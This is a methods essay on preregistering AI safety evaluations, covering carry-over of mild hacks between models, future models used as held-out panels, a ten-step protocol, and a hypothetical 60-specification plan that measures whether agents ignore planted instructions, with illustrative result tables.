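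The published results for each model provide a baseline for these percentages. On the diet task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reach the threshold. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over. The observed figure is close to that, at 72.7%, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. On the review task, only 12% of usable results reach the threshold, but 26% of hacks carried over. Four of the six hacks that carried over involved prompts containing ten reviews at once, so a configuration can sometimes exploit a weakness that several models share.

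Most of the diet hacks were also very mild. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and a conventional one-sided test would require at least 59. Only two of the 44 hacks reach 59%. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but the study provides little evidence about whether strong hacks would carry over.

They also checked some ways of gaming the protocol. When a researcher registers the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far, at least 60% of hacks still fail on the next model. When the eligible models come from a single company, at least 50% fail, though some of these groups are very small. They also created real effects by resampling the diet data, and these effects showed up on the next model about as often as when the same model was measured again.

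Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not give the same protection. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a false finding, and a researcher free to try different configurations could have found it.

### From one new model to a panel

In machine learning, a held-out sample is data that the analyst sets aside while choosing the method and uses only for the final test. Future models can serve as a held-out sample, and because they aren't available when the analyst chooses the method, readers don't have to trust that the analyst left them alone. Thomas and colleagues needed only one new model for their test, but estimating a capability-adjusted group difference requires a panel of new models.

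An analyst can still test a registered prediction with a single new model. With index A from the six-model example, the untreated models follow the line 46 + 0.4 × capability. An analyst could register that line, which predicts a score of 64 for a new untreated model with a capability of 45. If a treated model with that capability scored 70, it would be 6 points above the line. That gap would be useful evidence about one model, but it couldn't separate the effect of the safety method from the effects of everything else the developer did.

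A new panel takes longer to collect. The 20 models in the study came out over about ten months. The median wait from a random date to the next release was about ten days. At that rate, 24 models would take roughly a year. Including more developers would shorten the wait and make the groups less dependent on a few companies.

The new panel also covers a different population of models. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the relation between capability and misalignment safety looked different in the newer models, though chance could explain the change. A finding about 2026 models that does not hold for 2027 models may still have been correct for the earlier ones. Developers could also use a published plan to train their next models to do well on the named tests. Keeping the safety questions private reduces this risk.

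If a report must cover existing models, the next best option is to register the plan and then collect new safety scores with questions that no one has run on those models. The plan should list the earlier scores the analyst has seen.

### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below combines advice from Vaccaro, Thomas and colleagues, and STREAM with the earlier work on specification curves and causal diagrams. It also adds a test on simulated data in step 8.

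1. **State the estimand and draw the causal diagram.** One sentence names the outcome, the groups and the population of models. The diagram shows how safety training, capability and the safety score may affect each other.
2. **List the capability covariates with a reason for each.** The plan names the source and version of each index, and says whether safety training could change it.
3. **Write panel rules that do not depend on results.** An outsider should be able to decide whether a new model qualifies without seeing its safety score.
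4. **Choose the functional forms.** Every form must give results in the same unit.
5. **List the excluded specifications with reasons.** These are the ones that a critic would expect to find. A critic who disagrees can then add them in a separate curve.
6. **Choose the summary statistics.** They should include the median, the share of positive estimates and a separate median for each option. The plan also says how the intervals allow for related models, and whether the panel can support a joint test.
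7. **Write the decision rule.** It links each phrase that the report may use to numbers.
8. **Freeze the code and test it on simulated data.** The analyst sets the true effect in artificial data, at zero and at several other values, and checks how often the code reaches the right conclusion.
9. **Plan for missing scores and changed models.** The rules cover unusable answers, absent capability scores and companies that update a model without renaming it.
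10. **Keep a log of deviations.** Each entry gives the date, the change, the reason and whether anyone had seen the results. Where possible, the report also shows the result without the change.

The later steps have precedents. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, registered a policy for missing values in an outcome based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it lists its deviations from the plan. Its registration predates the public manuscript, which is a weaker guarantee than predating the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a general protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

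Step 10 is easy to neglect. For example, Gringras's scaffolding study omits the permutation test from its plan, and readers could notice the omission only because the plan existed.

### A registration for 60 specifications

Suppose an independent evaluator wants to know whether a safety method makes agents better at ignoring instructions that an attacker planted in a document. The hypothetical registration below combines five covariates, four panels and three functional forms, for a total of 60 specifications.

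| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average difference in the share of 500 private tasks in which the agent ignores the planted instruction, between chat models with and without the method, at equal general capability, among models released in the months after registration |
| Causal diagram | Capability may affect both the use of the method and the safety score; the method is assumed not to change general capability |
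| Covariates (5) | ECI; principal component of twelve benchmarks; ability score from a private question set; average of three new reasoning tests; ECI for software engineering |
| Panels (4) | Models released within nine or ten months of registration, with at least 75% or 90% valid answers |
| Functional forms (3) | Straight line; logit converted to points at the panel's median capability; capability as ranks |
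| Excluded | MMLU alone (too narrow); LMArena rating (voters may penalise refusals); task success (possible mediator, separate curve); partial rank correlations (not in points) |
| Summaries | Median; share above zero; median for each option; 95% interval for a reference specification, using developer averages |
| Missing scores | A model needs all five capability scores by a fixed date; the report lists those that lack one |
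| Changed models | Run safety and capability tests within the same two weeks; save the version name returned with every answer; rerun both if it changes |

The reference specification uses the ECI, the nine-month window, the 75% threshold and a straight-line fit. The evaluators choose it in advance, in the plan, so that they can report one interval without picking the most convenient one.

All the covariates are broad measures of ability except the software engineering index. The evaluator includes it because agents that are good with software may be better at telling a user's request from text in a document. Its inclusion is the least certain choice, and Del Giudice and Gangestad might put it in a separate curve. The ECI and its software version also share benchmarks, so they are not independent checks. Reporting a median for each covariate lets readers see what each index contributes.

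The rule about missing scores keeps the panel the same when the covariate changes. Without it, switching from the ECI to another index could also bring in a dozen small models that have no ECI score, and readers couldn't tell which change moved the estimate. But the finding then applies only to models with all five scores. If many models lack one, the evaluator should say so next to the main result.

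The evidence that a developer used the method must also be independent of the results. The plan could require a public statement from the developer before a fixed date and exclude models whose status is unclear. Guessing a model's status from its behaviour would be circular, because a high safety score would make the evaluator more likely to classify the model as treated.

### When may the report say "safer at equal capability"?

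The registered rule allows these words only if the median adjusted difference is at least 3 points, at least 90% of the estimates (54 of 60) are above zero, and the 95% interval for the reference specification lies above zero. These thresholds are illustrative. An evaluator could defend a minimum of 3 points if, for instance, repeated runs of the safety test usually differ by 1 or 2 points.

With a minimum effect alone, the rate of false alarms would depend on the standard error. Suppose the method does nothing and the 60 estimates rise and fall together. The median would still reach 3 points about 5% of the time if the standard error were 1.8 points, and about 16% of the time if it were 3. The condition on the interval limits false alarms in both cases, provided its assumptions hold.

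That extra protection makes real effects harder to confirm. Suppose 12 developers supply two models each. After averaging by developer and estimating three coefficients, nine degrees of freedom remain, so the interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way. With a standard error of 1.8, the estimate must exceed about 4.1 points to pass. A method with a true effect of 5 points would pass about 70% of the time. The evaluator would learn this from the simulations in step 8, before registration, and could then wait for more models or accept the risk of missing a real effect.

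If the curve fails the rule but would pass without one option, the report must name that option and may not use the words "safer at equal capability". The 60 specifications contain 12 options (five covariates, four panels and three forms), so an evaluator who could drop any one of them would have 12 extra chances to pass. All other results count as unresolved.

Here are three invented results for the same plan. Each covariate row gives the median of 12 estimates in points and, in brackets, the number of estimates above zero.

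| | Robust | Dependent on one choice | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 5.1 (12) | 5.2 (12) | 3.4 (10) |
| Principal component | 4.7 (12) | 4.8 (12) | 0.8 (7) |
| Private question set | 5.4 (12) | 5.5 (12) | 2.6 (9) |
| New reasoning tests | 4.2 (12) | 4.4 (12) | −1.2 (4) |
| ECI for software engineering | 2.9 (10) | −1.9 (1) | 1.5 (8) |
| Median of all 60 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Estimates above zero | 58 (97%) | 49 (82%) | 38 (63%) |
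| 95% interval, reference specification | 0.7 to 8.9 | 0.9 to 9.1 | −1.2 to 7.0 |

In the robust case, the report could read: "Models trained with the method were safer at equal capability. The median difference was 4.6 points, and 58 of 60 estimates favoured the method. The reference interval runs from 0.7 to 8.9 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain."

The middle column has the same median, but its summary would be different: "The result depends on how capability is measured. The method's models scored about 5 points higher under four broad indexes, but about 2 points lower under an index of software engineering." The evaluator would then have to find out whether skill with software affects resistance to planted instructions, which choosing the four indexes because they agree would not answer.

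For the last column, the report might state: "The analyses do not show whether the method's models are safer at equal capability. The median difference was 1.5 points, and 38 of 60 estimates favoured the method." It should not claim that the method makes no difference, because the reference interval includes an advantage of up to 7 points.

A report about a possible hazard would need a different rule, because missing a real danger may cost more than a false alarm.

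### What outsiders need to rerun the curve

The most important file is a very small table with one row for each of the 24 models. It would list each model's exact version, developer and release date, the evidence for whether it received the method, and its numbers of safe, unsafe and invalid answers. It would also include every capability score with its source and date. Anyone with this table, the code, the list of specifications and the 60 results could rerun the curve, remove an index or add one.

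The table should include models that the evaluator tested and then excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't check whether the panel rules were followed or how much the exclusions changed the result.

Checking the safety scores themselves requires the prompts, the answers and the grader's instructions, some of which may have to stay private. STREAM allows evaluators to withhold sensitive details from the public report if they share them with an independent third party, which then adds a statement to the report. The same arrangement could work here, with the third party regrading a sample of the answers.

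The 60 regressions take seconds to run, so computing time is no reason to omit any of them. Running the models is the expensive part. If each model answers 6,000 benchmark questions, 1,000 reasoning questions, 500 private questions and 500 safety tasks, 24 models produce 192,000 answers. Agent tasks can take many steps each, and a second grader adds to the cost. An evaluator with little money could use fewer covariates and report which ones it left out because of cost. Cutting the number of models would be worse, since the panel is already small.

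Outsiders also can't repeat the tests once a company has withdrawn a model or changed it without renaming it, so Vaccaro recommends archiving complete inputs and outputs. Others can then check the grading and the analysis, but they still can't test the old model on new questions.

### Who should hold the registration?

Someone other than the evaluator should also hold a copy of the plan, so that readers can verify its date. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted provide time stamps. Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted and published a version of its form adapted to language models.

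A researcher could still register many plans and mention only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. These measures make this riskier, but an evaluator could still spread different plans across several registries. A single public registry for AI evaluations would make abandoned plans easier to find.

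A government AI institute could keep the full text of a confidential plan. One of STREAM's model answers describes a developer that shares its criteria with the British and American institutes before testing. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Once the plan is public, readers can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash doesn't show how many other plans the evaluator made, so the institute should also publish the number it received for each evaluation.
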